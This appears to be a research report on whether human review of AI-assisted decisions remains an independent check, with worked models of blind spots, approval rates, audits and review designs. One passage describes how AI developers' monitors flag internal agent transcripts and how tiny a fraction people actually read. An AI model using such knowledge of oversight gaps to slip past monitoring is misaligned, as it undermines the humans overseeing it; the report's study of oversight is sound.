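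Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how much human review survives. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated rates project by project, so that the largest wouldn't dominate, and found that the typical project merged almost nothing unreviewed. Among projects that skipped reviews, 69 percent of AI agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes, which suggests that maintainers save their attention for riskier changes. Projects that skip review on lower-risk changes lose less than a company that skips it wherever the queue is longest.

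### Why the outcomes differ

Delayed discovery is a good measure of review only when errors surface often enough and without the reviewer's help. Suppose a benefits office signs 100 wrong rulings among 10,000 a year, and an assistant then makes referees careless and doubles the number of wrong ones to 200. If 80 percent of wrong rulings are later discovered, the office sees 160 instead of 80 and will investigate. If only 5 percent are discovered, it sees ten instead of five and may attribute the increase to chance. The MASAI researchers were close to the first situation, although they needed two years and more than 100,000 women. Cigna was in the second by its own estimate, and the software company doesn't know which situation it is in.

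The cases also differ in how the organisations saved effort. The trial dropped entire second readings, but the remaining radiologist still had to read the mammogram. Cigna's doctors still signed off on cases but no longer read them, and the company sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. At the software company, the reviewers' load doubled, and their extra reviews were mostly approvals without comment.

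Cigna also kept the money when a refusal was wrong and the patient didn't appeal, which gave it little reason to look for such errors. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that from a cost perspective it makes sense to deny everything and "see which ones come back on appeal". A public screening programme gains nothing from missing a cancer that it may later have to treat. The software company falls between the two, because its own engineers and customers are affected by its bugs, but its target counted only merged pull requests.

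We can't tell from three cases which of these differences matters most, because Cigna did worse than the Swedish trial on every one of them. The trial also had researchers whose job was to count interval cancers. A hospital that copied the trial's reading rule without counting interval cancers would get the 44 percent saving at once, but wouldn't learn whether its radiologists were missing more cancers.

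## At what level of assistance does review stop being an independent human check?

Review stops being an independent check when the reviewer can no longer catch errors that the assistant misses. A Swedish radiologist reading a low-risk mammogram alone still examined the image, so she could find a cancer that the software hadn't marked. A Cigna doctor who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds couldn't catch errors, even though the software had only compared codes. An organisation therefore can't judge whether review is independent from the level of assistance alone. It also has to test what its reviewers add, what they know, which errors they miss and whether they really make the decision.

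### Contribution: what does only the reviewer catch?

The contribution test compares the reviewed decisions with those the AI tools would have issued on their own. If the assistant flags a wrong date and the referee accepts the correction, the office could have made the same correction without her. Her contribution is the errors she catches that the tools would have missed, plus the false flags she dismisses. Under Chohlas-Wood's assumptions for food benefits, one flag in five would be false.

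Suppose she spends three minutes on each of 1,000 rulings, 3,000 minutes in all. If an escaped error wastes 600 minutes and a repair takes 10, each error that only she catches saves 590 minutes, so she has to catch at least six to make up for the time she spends. Each correct ruling she wrongly overturns wastes about as much time as one catch saves. The reviewer in the earlier example, whose assistant was wrong in 2 percent of cases, caught nine mistakes in 1,000 cases but overturned 98 correct verdicts, so her review would lose time overall however quickly she worked.

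The quality of the final decisions doesn't show how much the AI and the reviewer each contributed. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) gives an example in which an AI succeeds on 67 percent of tasks and a reviewer corrects 70 percent of its errors, so 90 percent of the finished work is right. Anyone who judges the AI by the finished work will think it about a third better than it is, and may then cut the review that corrected its errors. Azevedo calls this masking. Masking can also make the reviewer look better than she is, when the assistant finds the errors and the record credits her with correcting them. To apply the test, an office has to keep the AI's original draft and record who found each error.

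### Information: what does she know that the AI doesn't?

In Amin and colleagues' model of overlapping evidence, the value of a piece of information is how much it could reduce the expected loss from a decision if someone used it perfectly, so a fact that never changes a decision has no value. They measure what an AI adds to a person as the value of both sources together minus the value of the person's knowledge alone. The information test instead subtracts the value of the AI's knowledge, which gives what the person adds. In their model, she adds nothing if the AI already has all her evidence, however accurate she is by herself.

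A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still provide a useful check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 appeals depend on whether the claimant is telling the truth. The AI gets 60 of those right, and a referee who heard the testimony gets 80 right. Having her decide those 100 would produce 20 more correct rulings, even if the AI is better on the other 900. A referee who read only the AI's summary of the hearing might get the same 60 right, in which case her review would add no correct rulings.

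Nevada's tool reviews the hearing material, so the referee's extra knowledge is limited to what that material leaves out, such as how a witness behaved. Amin and colleagues point out that the overlap can change when an AI gains access to new kinds of source, or when people change what they pay attention to. A reviewer who works the same way next year could fail this test if her office starts giving the tool video of the hearings.

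### Overlap: does she miss the errors the AI makes?

A reviewer who knows things the AI doesn't may still miss the same mistakes if she doesn't apply that knowledge. The overlap test therefore uses the coincident-failure ratio, which compares how often she misses the AI's own errors with how often she misses planted ones. A ratio well above 1 means she is much more likely to miss the AI's own errors, which are the ones her review most needs to catch.

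Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error, because a reviewer may be independent of the AI on arithmetic but not on legal exceptions. He also wants organisations to measure it again whenever a model changes. He expects the ratio to be higher when the reviewer sees the AI's verdict before recording her own, but this is a hypothesis with only indirect support. Any such test has to be done with the assistant switched on, since that is how she works.

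### Authority: who decides when the person in charge is uninformed?

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. Each may put effort into learning which is best. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves whatever he proposes, because a project she chose blindly could be much worse. In that case he has real authority, even though she could overrule him.

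Let E be the chance that she is informed, e the chance that he is, and B what her favourite project is worth to her. His favourite is worth a fraction α (alpha) of that to her on average. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she expects to gain:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Each increase in E is therefore worth (1 − αe) × B to her. The more often he has a proposal, and the better his proposals suit her, the less she gains by investigating. An AI assistant always has a proposal, so e is 1. If a wrong ruling is worth nothing to her, 1 − α is the AI's error rate. Her reward for investigating therefore shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate, which is also why it takes such large incentives to keep reviewers attentive when the AI is nearly always right. If she works out one ruling in ten for herself, she has real authority over that one, and the AI's recommendation settles the other nine.

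In one respect, relying on an AI assistant is worse than relying on a human subordinate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate works harder when his superior interferes less, so the superior can gain from knowing less. An AI assistant doesn't need that encouragement, so a reviewer who knows less gains only the time she saves.

An uninformed superior may still have some power. Aghion and Tirole note that if she knows one option would be harmful and the subordinate can prove he isn't proposing it, she can refuse to sign until he does. This requires "hard" information, which she can verify without effort. A referee could similarly refuse to sign any ruling that doesn't link each finding to a page in the file. If the assistant gives only a verdict, she has nothing to verify and can only accept or reject it.

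When the reviewer gets involved also matters. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after receiving it. A referee who first sees a case as a finished draft is in much the same position. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep final approval. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate the recommendation.

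One way to apply the authority test is to ask whether the reviewer would also have signed off if the AI had recommended the opposite. If so, the AI had real authority.

### The five levels compared

The table gives the likely result at each level for a reviewer who uses the assistant in the way its design encourages.

| Level | Contribution | Information | Overlap | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
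| 1. Sorts cases | Only in cases she opens | Helps only in cases she opens | Misses every error in unopened cases | Hers in cases she opens |
| 2. Fetches evidence | She still makes the judgment | Useful if she has another source | Shares errors caused by missing documents | Mostly hers |
| 3. Flags errors | Dismisses false flags | Used only if she reads beyond the flags | Shares the blind spot | Hers on flagged points |
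| 4. Recommends a verdict | Small; wrong overrides may outweigh it | Depends on her own contact with the case | Probably high | The AI's, unless she works out the case |
| 5. Drafts the decision | As at level 4, without having to write reasons | As at level 4 | Probably high | The AI's, unless she already knows the case |

The experiments on wrong suggestions were small or short, but they suggest that independence begins to weaken at level 3, where breast-screening readers missed more of the cancers that had no prompt. By level 4, independence mostly depends on whether the reviewer has her own knowledge of the case or works it out for herself.

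A low level of assistance doesn't guarantee an independent check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how AI developers monitor the agents working inside their own companies. Anthropic's figures imply that its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of those, so people see at most about one transcript in a million. OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated between one and ten of every 100,000 internal coding runs for review. Reviewers may judge the transcripts they read entirely independently, but they can't catch anything in the transcripts that the monitors passed over. A Nevada referee at level 5 who held the hearing herself may be a better check on the AI than these reviewers.

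### What a blind spot costs

The search model in *Counting the Bandages* does not include blind spots. The extension below, which adds them, is an invented and untested illustration. As before, 5 percent of draft rulings are wrong, the assistant cuts the referee's detection time from 5 minutes to 1, and an escaped error costs 600 minutes. In the extension, the assistant does not flag 20 percent of the errors, and the referee checks only what it flags.

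Out of every 100 drafts, four contain an error she can find with the assistant's help and one contains a hidden error. She checks until the findable errors fall to her threshold of 0.17 per 100, which takes ln(4/0.17) ≈ 3.2 minutes per ruling. She repairs 3.8 errors per 100 rulings at 10 minutes each. She misses the hidden error and the remaining 0.17 findable errors, so 1.17 percent of rulings are wrong after her review.

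| Per ruling | Unaided | Assistant without a blind spot | Assistant with a 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 8.9 min | 3.4 min | 3.2 min |
| Repairs | 0.4 min | 0.5 min | 0.4 min |
| Later work on escaped errors | 5.1 min | 1.0 min | 7.0 min |
| Total | 14.4 min | 4.9 min | 10.6 min |
| Escape rate | 0.85% | 0.17% | 1.17% |

The assistant appeared to save 9.5 minutes per ruling but actually saves 3.8, about 60 percent less. Each additional percentage point in the blind spot reduces the saving by nearly 0.3 minutes. At about 34 percent, the 1.7 hidden errors per 100 rulings take up nearly ten minutes per ruling, which cancels the saving. Between 14 and 34 percent, the office still saves time, but more errors escape than when she worked unaided.

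Both limits depend heavily on what an escaped error costs.

| Cost of an escaped error | Total unaided | Total assisted, no blind spot | Blind spot above which more errors escape than unaided | Blind spot at which the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 8.7 min | 3.8 min | 42% | 63% |
| 600 minutes | 14.4 min | 4.9 min | 14% | 34% |
| 1,200 minutes | 17.9 min | 5.6 min | 7% | 21% |
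| 6,000 minutes | 26.0 min | 7.2 min | 1% | 6% |

If an escaped error does harm equivalent to less than 110 minutes of work, the unaided referee wouldn't check at all, so the assistant can't make things worse, however large its blind spot. The Los Angeles court was close to that position, since its staff had missed all six defective requests in a sample. If the harm is equivalent to 100 hours, even a 6 percent blind spot cancels the saving from using the assistant, and an office would struggle to measure a blind spot that small.

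After the referee in this example has followed the assistant's pointers, hidden errors remain in 1 percent of rulings, barely above the 0.85 percent at which an unaided search is worth her time. That justifies less than a minute of her own searching per ruling, which would save the office a net four seconds or so on average. The independent part of her review can therefore disappear without any laziness on her part, even if she correctly weighs her time against the harm from errors. Searching independently becomes worthwhile again if errors do more harm.

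The example also shows how planted errors can mislead an office. If the office plants errors of a kind the assistant can see, the assisted referee catches 96 percent of them, up from 83 percent without help, so the assistant looks like a success. But she catches only 77 percent of the drafting tool's own errors. She misses those 5.5 times as often as the planted ones, and the overlap test is meant to detect this difference.

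### No general threshold

Nobody seems to have published a general threshold at which review stops being independent. Existing thresholds are specific to particular models. For example, Amin and colleagues derive a cutoff of one half for harmful overlap, but it depends on their assumptions about how people combine evidence. Ghanem leaves the acceptable coincident-failure ratio to whoever is accountable for the system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of AI agents that one expert can reliably oversee as an open research question.

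Azevedo gives a formula for the share of outputs that someone has to review to reach a quality target. It divides the improvement needed by the AI's error rate times the reviewer's catch rate. If the AI is right 55 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 65 percent of errors, someone has to review at least 85 percent of the outputs to get 80 percent of them right.

His formula takes the catch rate as given, but in assisted review that rate is hard to determine. Suppose the referee's office wants 99 percent of rulings to be right and the AI gets 95 percent right. If the referee catches 80 percent of the AI's errors, she has to review every ruling. If she catches only 56 percent, as in the earlier example of overlap, by the formula she would have to review 143 percent of rulings, so even reviewing all of them would miss the target.

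### Why the change can be abrupt

In the models of delegation and pay, a small improvement in the AI could make a reviewer stop checking altogether. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), the point at which she stops also depends on her own accuracy. She accepts the AI's answer instead of working out her own if the AI's chance of being right is higher than hers minus an allowance for effort, which is the cost of that effort divided by what she has at stake. Suppose the referee is right 95 percent of the time when she works out a ruling, the effort costs her $2, and a right ruling is worth $100 more to her than a wrong one. The allowance is two percentage points, so she accepts the rulings of any AI that is right more than 93 percent of the time.

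Upgrading the AI from 92 to 94 percent accuracy would therefore end her independent work, but the accuracy of the final decisions would fall by only one point, which an audit could easily miss. If she could tell that the AI was better on some kinds of cases than others, she would hand them over one kind at a time, and the change would be gradual. It is most likely to be abrupt when every case looks equally safe to hand over.

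*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) finds a similar jump in a model of academic peer review. A scholar can decline to review a paper, review it properly, or accept and let AI do the work. As AI improves, the last option becomes more attractive, until at a critical level it beats declining. Less conscientious scholars who used to decline then begin to accept. The journal gets more reviewers just as their average effort falls, so an editor who counted completed reviews would think things were improving.

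A growing workload can also make review nominal. According to an argument that Naito cites, this happens when the volume of material persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, if capacity grows slowly, others can easily add to the volume, and reviewers or their employers are held responsible for detected errors. In the running example, the unaided referee spends about 9.3 minutes on each ruling, including repairs, so she can handle 45 in a seven-hour day. If 60 arrive, she can let 15 pile up each day or cut her time to seven minutes per ruling. In the search model, cutting her time raises the escape rate from 0.85 to about 1.3 percent, a gradual decline in review quality. But if she needs eight minutes to read the file before she can judge anything, a seven-minute limit means she signs every ruling without judging it.

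### What approval rates and review times can show

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before any particular failure gets through. Offices usually watch approval rates and review times, but neither helps much in detecting this overload. In each of the three invented offices below, the referee approves 98 percent of the AI's drafts.

| Office | AI drafts that are wrong | What she overturns | Wrong after review |
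|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Every wrong draft | 0% |
| B | 10% | One wrong draft in five | 8% |
| C | 2% | Only correct drafts (2% of the total) | 4% |

The approval rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches and how many correct drafts she overturns. The approval rate alone isn't enough to determine all three, so a high rate is consistent with both an accurate AI and a reviewer who approves drafts without checking them.

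Review times are no better as evidence of independent checking, because a useful assistant is supposed to shorten them. In the running example, the referee spends 3.4 minutes on each ruling if the assistant has no blind spot and 3.2 if it hides a fifth of the errors. That is a difference of only 13 seconds, while the escape rates differ sevenfold. The approval rate is misleading because it rises from 95.2 percent without a blind spot to 96.2 percent with one, which makes the drafts look better. Very different habits can also produce the same average time. A referee who spends three minutes on every ruling has the same average as one who spends nine minutes on one ruling in three and skips the rest.

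These figures can still prove that a check is missing. Nobody can read a medical file in Cigna's 1.2 seconds. A reviewer also can't have caught more wrong drafts than she overturned. If an audit finds that 5 percent of the AI's drafts are wrong and she overturns 1 percent, she has caught at most a fifth of the errors. Ghanem draws the same conclusion about a reviewer who never overrules an AI whose measured error rate isn't zero. The record has to be long enough, though, because an AI that is wrong 1 percent of the time will often make no mistakes in 100 rulings. The audit also has to examine the AI's drafts as they were before review, by some means other than the same assistant.

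### Can a dependent review still be worth having?

A review can fail all four tests and still be useful. Someone who receives a wrong ruling needs a person who answers for it, a way to challenge it, and some assurance that the office can stop a system that goes badly wrong. Ghanem argues that even where software can supply an independent check, people still have to decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for it, and be able to halt it. The ability to halt it is especially important because an attacker who has compromised the AI may also have compromised every check that runs on the same model.

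These are good reasons to keep people involved, but Ghanem points out that none of the three jobs requires a person to approve individual actions. An office can make one named manager responsible for which rulings may go out unread, and give that manager the power to stop the tool and regular practice in doing so. Checking and signing every ruling takes far more time, about 530 hours for 10,000 rulings at 3.2 minutes each. If 5 percent of claimants appealed, the same hours would give each of those 500 people a fresh hearing of about an hour. These hearings wouldn't replace checks, because many people with wrong rulings never appeal, but they would give those who do a new look at their case, which a signature doesn't.

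A signature also provides less accountability than it seems to. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that when approval is only ceremonial, the person who gave it may be held responsible for outcomes she couldn't meaningfully control. A claimant could then blame a reviewer who might not be able to explain the ruling, while the manager who chose the tool and set the workload might be overlooked.

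## Which ways of organising review keep human judgment independent, and what do they cost?

An office that wants both a fast assistant and an independent human check has to put back some of the work the assistant removed. In the running example, an assistant with a 20 percent blind spot saves 3.8 minutes per ruling, after counting later work on escaped errors. But 1.17 percent of rulings go out wrong, compared with 0.85 percent when the referee works alone. To reduce these errors, the office can change when she sees the assistant's advice, which cases she decides and how it learns about her mistakes.

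### Deciding before seeing the advice

A referee who records her decision before the assistant shows its own can't simply copy it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this order in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians, who had an hour to work on up to six written cases. One group gave each case to a customised version of GPT-4 at the start. The other group first wrote their own answers, using resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the same tool, which replied with its own diagnoses and a comparison of the two views, and the physicians kept or revised their answers.

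The physicians who answered first scored 75 percent before they saw the AI's reply and 82 percent afterwards. Those who started with the AI scored 85 percent. Chance could easily explain this 3-point gap, but the AI-first group's 8.9-point lead on the final diagnosis and next steps is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.026). Deciding first may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat when the AI is good, and this one scored at least 87 percent alone. Deciding first also took longer, at 688 seconds per case instead of 631. The difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

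The trial included no deliberate AI errors, so it can't show whether deciding first helped physicians catch them, which is the main reason to adopt the arrangement. But the physicians didn't seem to cling to their first answers. After they saw the AI's reply, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The AI can also conform to the human's answer when it goes second. In the trial by Everett and colleagues mentioned earlier, the model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it answered second and 3 percent when it answered first. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's view, but the physicians had pasted both into the same message. An office can easily avoid this by sending the AI the case without the referee's answer, storing its reply, and showing it to the referee only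 after she has recorded her own decision. Amoei and colleagues likewise recommend that clinicians judge first or in parallel.

The larger burden is the referee's time. If she searches each draft for her usual 8.9 minutes and then spends 1.4 minutes on whatever the assistant flags, 0.34 percent of rulings are still wrong. The total is 12.8 minutes per ruling, which keeps only 1.6 of the 3.8 minutes saved. Compared with ordinary assisted review, she spends about seven more minutes per ruling and prevents 0.83 wrong rulings per hundred, which is worthwhile if preventing one wrong ruling is worth more than about 14 hours of work. This assumes that she searches as hard as before, even though she knows the assistant will look too.

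### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

An office can also divide the cases, so that the AI decides some alone and people decide the others without its advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer a way to choose the split without testing every arrangement. They show people x, the AI's probability that a statement is true, and measure V(x), the share of statements people then classify correctly at each x. They also calibrate the AI, so that 80 percent of the statements it rates 80 percent likely are true. The AI's own classification is then correct with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone wherever that probability exceeds V(x).

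Economists call V a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows it doesn't need to know why people respond to the AI as they do. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer chose what to show them.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve with 1,501 Americans recruited online, who each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia and earned 35 cents per correct answer. When GPT-4o rated a statement 50 percent likely, people were right 62 percent of the time. When GPT-4o gave a probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have done better by following it. The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

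| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability every time | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three levels of AI confidence | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest alone | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Same split, but people see the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

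Splitting the cases between the AI and people captured nearly all of the gain. Helping people with their share added 0.2 points, which could be chance. People who judged the uncertain statements without seeing the AI's probability were therefore almost as accurate, and their judgment stayed independent. The curve had predicted the accuracy of every arrangement to within 1.6 points, which makes the method credible for this task.

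It may work less well when a referee reads the same file as the AI. The participants' judgments correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), and Agarwal and colleagues note that their assumption usually fails when a person and an AI use the same evidence.

Splitting the work also means that no person checks the AI's confident mistakes. In the arrangement where people decided alone, the AI gave the statements it marked false an average 24 percent probability of being true, and those it marked true an average of 81 percent. About a fifth of its verdicts were therefore wrong. Sending all the statements it judged to people would have lowered accuracy, because people would have changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. But accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight. A benefits office might let the AI approve claims alone but have a person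 review every proposed refusal, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food.

The AI's confidence ratings also have to stay reliable. An office can recalibrate the AI if it knows the right answers to a sample of cases, but once the AI alone decides the cases it is confident about, staff no longer produce those answers in their normal work. A new kind of forged pay stub could then make the AI wrong in hundreds of cases that it rates 95 percent certain. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives a minimum amount of human effort for releasing AI answers unreviewed while keeping their error rate under control, which suggests that some expert checking is unavoidable.

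People's share of the work also shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues combined their curve with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best split still sent some cases to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case.

Cases can be divided by how confident the AI is, or by whether they depend on information it lacks. According to the meeting report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard has proposed that AI read the scans it is sure of and doctors read the rest, with AI help only when the doctors are unsure. But he also ran an experiment on radiologists with Agarwal, Moehring and Salz. The latest version of the paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI predictions didn't improve diagnoses on average, while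 contextual information that the AI lacked did. That supports sending appeals that depend on testimony to a referee, however confident the AI is.

### Measuring what gets through

An office that keeps its current workflow can still measure how many errors get past the referee, for example by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many she misses. The rate at which errors get past her is the share she misses times the AI's error rate, which the office has to measure separately on unreviewed drafts. If she misses about 20 percent, the office needs about 250 planted errors to measure that share to within 5 points.

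Planted errors can badly understate the escape rate if they are easier to find than the AI's own errors. In the running example, the assisted referee's 4 percent miss rate would imply an escape rate of 0.2 percent, but the true rate is 1.17 percent.

Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, even without a bonus for catching them. Ghanem cites a review in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied.

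The most direct method is to draw a random sample of signed rulings and have someone else decide each one again from the original file, without seeing the assistant's output or the referee's decision. The share found to be wrong estimates the escape rate, including errors in the assistant's blind spot. State auditors in the food-benefit programme already do something similar, as Chohlas-Wood describes. Every month they draw a random sample of households, re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information, so they can find errors in an assistant's blind spot, such as a job that the applicant never disclosed.

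Random audits have to be large because few errors get past review. If an office re-decided 1,000 rulings and found 12 errors, the true rate could be from 0.7 to 2.1 percent. Measuring a rate of 1.17 percent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,800 rulings. The office would need about 15,000 assisted and 15,000 unassisted rulings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that assistance had raised the rate from 0.85 to 1.17 percent.

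Auditing only the rulings where the referee agreed with the AI would hardly shrink the sample, because she signs 96 percent of drafts unchanged in the running example. Those rulings contain every AI mistake that she accepted, and Amoei and colleagues warn that agreement may be "shared success or shared failure". But leaving out the other rulings would hide the correct drafts that she wrongly overturned. Sampling risky cases more heavily helps only a little. If half of the escaped errors fell in a tenth of the rulings, the best allocation would cut the sample by about a fifth, and the office would have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

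In the search model, a person needs about 25 minutes to find 99 percent of the errors in a ruling, so re-deciding 1,000 rulings would take about 417 hours. That is 2.5 minutes per ruling for an office that issues 10,000 a year, or two thirds of the time the assistant saves, and 15 seconds per ruling for an office that issues 100,000. Amoei and colleagues would also require a new audit after any material change to the AI, so frequent updates could multiply the time spent on audits.

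### Keeping some ordinary search

Checking only what the assistant flags is fast, but it means reviewers don't look for the errors the assistant misses. In Chohlas-Wood's food-benefit simulation, AI flags alone brought 19 of 27 high-error jurisdictions below the 6 percent threshold, and flags combined with ordinary search brought 26 below it.

The ordinary search helps if the assistant detects less than expected. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI could detect a narrower range of errors, flags alone worked in only 14 jurisdictions, but flags combined with the ordinary search still worked in 25.

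Ordinary search takes a lot of time per error corrected because most of what reviewers read is correct. Under the simulation's assumptions, an hour spent on flags corrects about 7.7 errors. If one in ten parts of a file contained an error (a rate made up for illustration), an hour of ordinary search would correct 0.3. The real gap may be smaller. Chohlas-Wood assumes each part of a file takes ten minutes, but cites a state where experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five. Those caseworkers looked only for income errors, however, and the case study gives no count of the errors they missed.

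Combining flag checks with ordinary search preserves less independent checking than it appears to. Reviewers never search a flagged case beyond its flags, so if an applicant has a mistyped wage and an undisclosed job, they may correct only the wage. Searching the rest of flagged cases, however, generally left more errors uncorrected for the same staff time. Reviewers also start on unflagged cases only after checking every flag, so a state that could reach 6 percent with flags alone might stop there and do no ordinary search. To keep ordinary search as a safeguard, it would have to set aside a fixed share of staff time for unflagged cases.

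### Giving reasons and practising alone

Another approach requires the reviewer to commit to reasons before she can sign. Designers call this cognitive forcing, and the evidence for it is mixed. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine when they had to form a judgment before seeing its answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a controlled trial in which cognitive forcing didn't reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. The results may differ because software can withhold an answer until the reviewer commits, while a thinking strategy works only if she remembers to use it.

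A reviewer can also copy her reasons from the assistant's explanation, so the office should ask for them before showing it. This is a lighter version of deciding first. If she took two minutes to write two sentences of reasons, doing so for every ruling would use up more than half of the 3.8 minutes saved. Asking for reasons in a random fifth of cases would add 24 seconds per ruling on average, but she might think less carefully about the others.

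Regularly working without the assistant addresses the loss of skill. Ghanem recommends it, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that as automation becomes more reliable, people take over less often, but in harder situations and with less practice. If the referee decided one ruling in ten without the assistant, the office would lose a tenth of the time the assistant saves, or about 23 seconds per ruling on average.

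Nobody has shown that so little practice is enough. The Polish endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway, although a heavier workload may have caused that. In Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation, with illustrative values, a worker who does a tenth of her tasks herself ends up with a skill of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one who does half ends up at 0.33. These results are a reason to test reviewers without the assistant instead of assuming that scheduled practice works.

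### Checkers built differently

An office can leave fewer errors unflagged by adding a second assistant that misses different ones. If two assistants each miss 20 percent of errors and half of those misses coincide, only 10 percent of errors would go unflagged by both. In the running example, this would lower the escape rate from 1.17 to 0.67 percent and the total time from 10.6 to 7.7 minutes per ruling. Unlike the other additions to assisted review, a second assistant could increase the time saved. However, it would also raise false flags, and two extra ones per ruling at a minute and a half each would cancel the time gain.

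How useful a second assistant is depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the first's, and choosing a different brand doesn't guarantee a small overlap. Ghanem reports on a study in which nine AI models wrote about 331,000 programs and made broadly the same security mistakes. In another experiment, taking a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But a separate study found that combining five versions gave less than half the improvement expected from independent ones, and that the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the instructions. No model checked another's work in these studies, so the evidence is indirect.

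Ghanem prefers fixed rules to another learned model where rules can do the checking. A rule-based program can check a date or a sum, but not whether a claimant had a good reason to quit her job.

Alex Moehring suggests a third approach in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Developers could train an AI to focus on information the person isn't already using. This might make the AI less accurate but more useful.

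However many tools check a draft, a referee who only follows them still can't catch the errors that all of them miss.

### The arrangements compared

The times below are per ruling in the running example, an office that issues 10,000 rulings a year. The times for written reasons and unaided practice are based on the invented figures above.

| Arrangement | Cost per decision | Dependence addressed | Quality of evidence |
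|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | 7 min more of the referee's time; 2.2 min after counting errors avoided | Copying the AI; its blind spot | One trial of 70 physicians, with no planted AI errors |
| AI decides confident cases | Saves time (two thirds of human time in the fact-checking test) | Copying the AI, but only in cases left to people | Large experiment, but online raters and one task |
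| Planted errors | About 0.1 min to review 250 a year, plus the work of making them | Inattention | Good theory, little testing on working reviewers |
| Random unaided re-review of 1,000 rulings, or of agreements | 2.5 min | Measures all kinds, prevents none directly | Sound statistics; food-benefit audits already do it |
| Ordinary search of unflagged cases | 10 min per part of a file in the simulation | The assistant's blind spot | Simulation only |
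| Written reasons | 2 min if required every time | Signing without thinking | Mixed trials |
| One ruling in ten unaided | 0.4 min | Loss of skill | Almost no direct evidence |
| Different AI model or fixed rules | Software and extra false flags; may save time overall | Errors shared between AI tools | Indirect, mostly from programming |

An office can use some of these hours both to give referees practice and to measure its escape rate, by having them take turns re-deciding a random sample of each other's signed rulings without the assistant. At 10,000 rulings a year, the office would still keep about 1.3 of the 3.8 minutes saved.

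A small office would struggle to do the same. Re-deciding 1,000 of its 2,000 rulings a year would add 12.5 minutes per ruling, more than the 9.5 minutes that even an assistant with no blind spot would save. The office could pool its audit with others that use the same tool, but the combined result might hide one office whose referees had stopped checking cases for themselves.

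## What happens when competing organisations choose how much review to buy?

The organisation that pays for review often isn't the one that suffers from the errors. In the running example, re-deciding a sample of rulings takes 2.5 minutes per ruling, and having the referee decide before she sees the assistant's advice takes about seven. A legislature can order a public agency to spend that time, but a firm with competitors will weigh that time against the benefit to itself.

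### Review as a cost per decision

Formal models of delegation to AI mostly treat human oversight as a cost per decision, which limits how much an organisation can usefully delegate. Oversight can use up much of what AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* cites GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI models on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failures, GPT-5 sped up the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times. Even if the model had made no mistakes, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents, which are sold mainly on their ability to work without supervision.

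Naito writes the limit as a budget, V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the minutes each one needs, and C is the reviewers' available time. If volume outgrows the budget, each item gets less time. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion leaves examiners fewer hours per application. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

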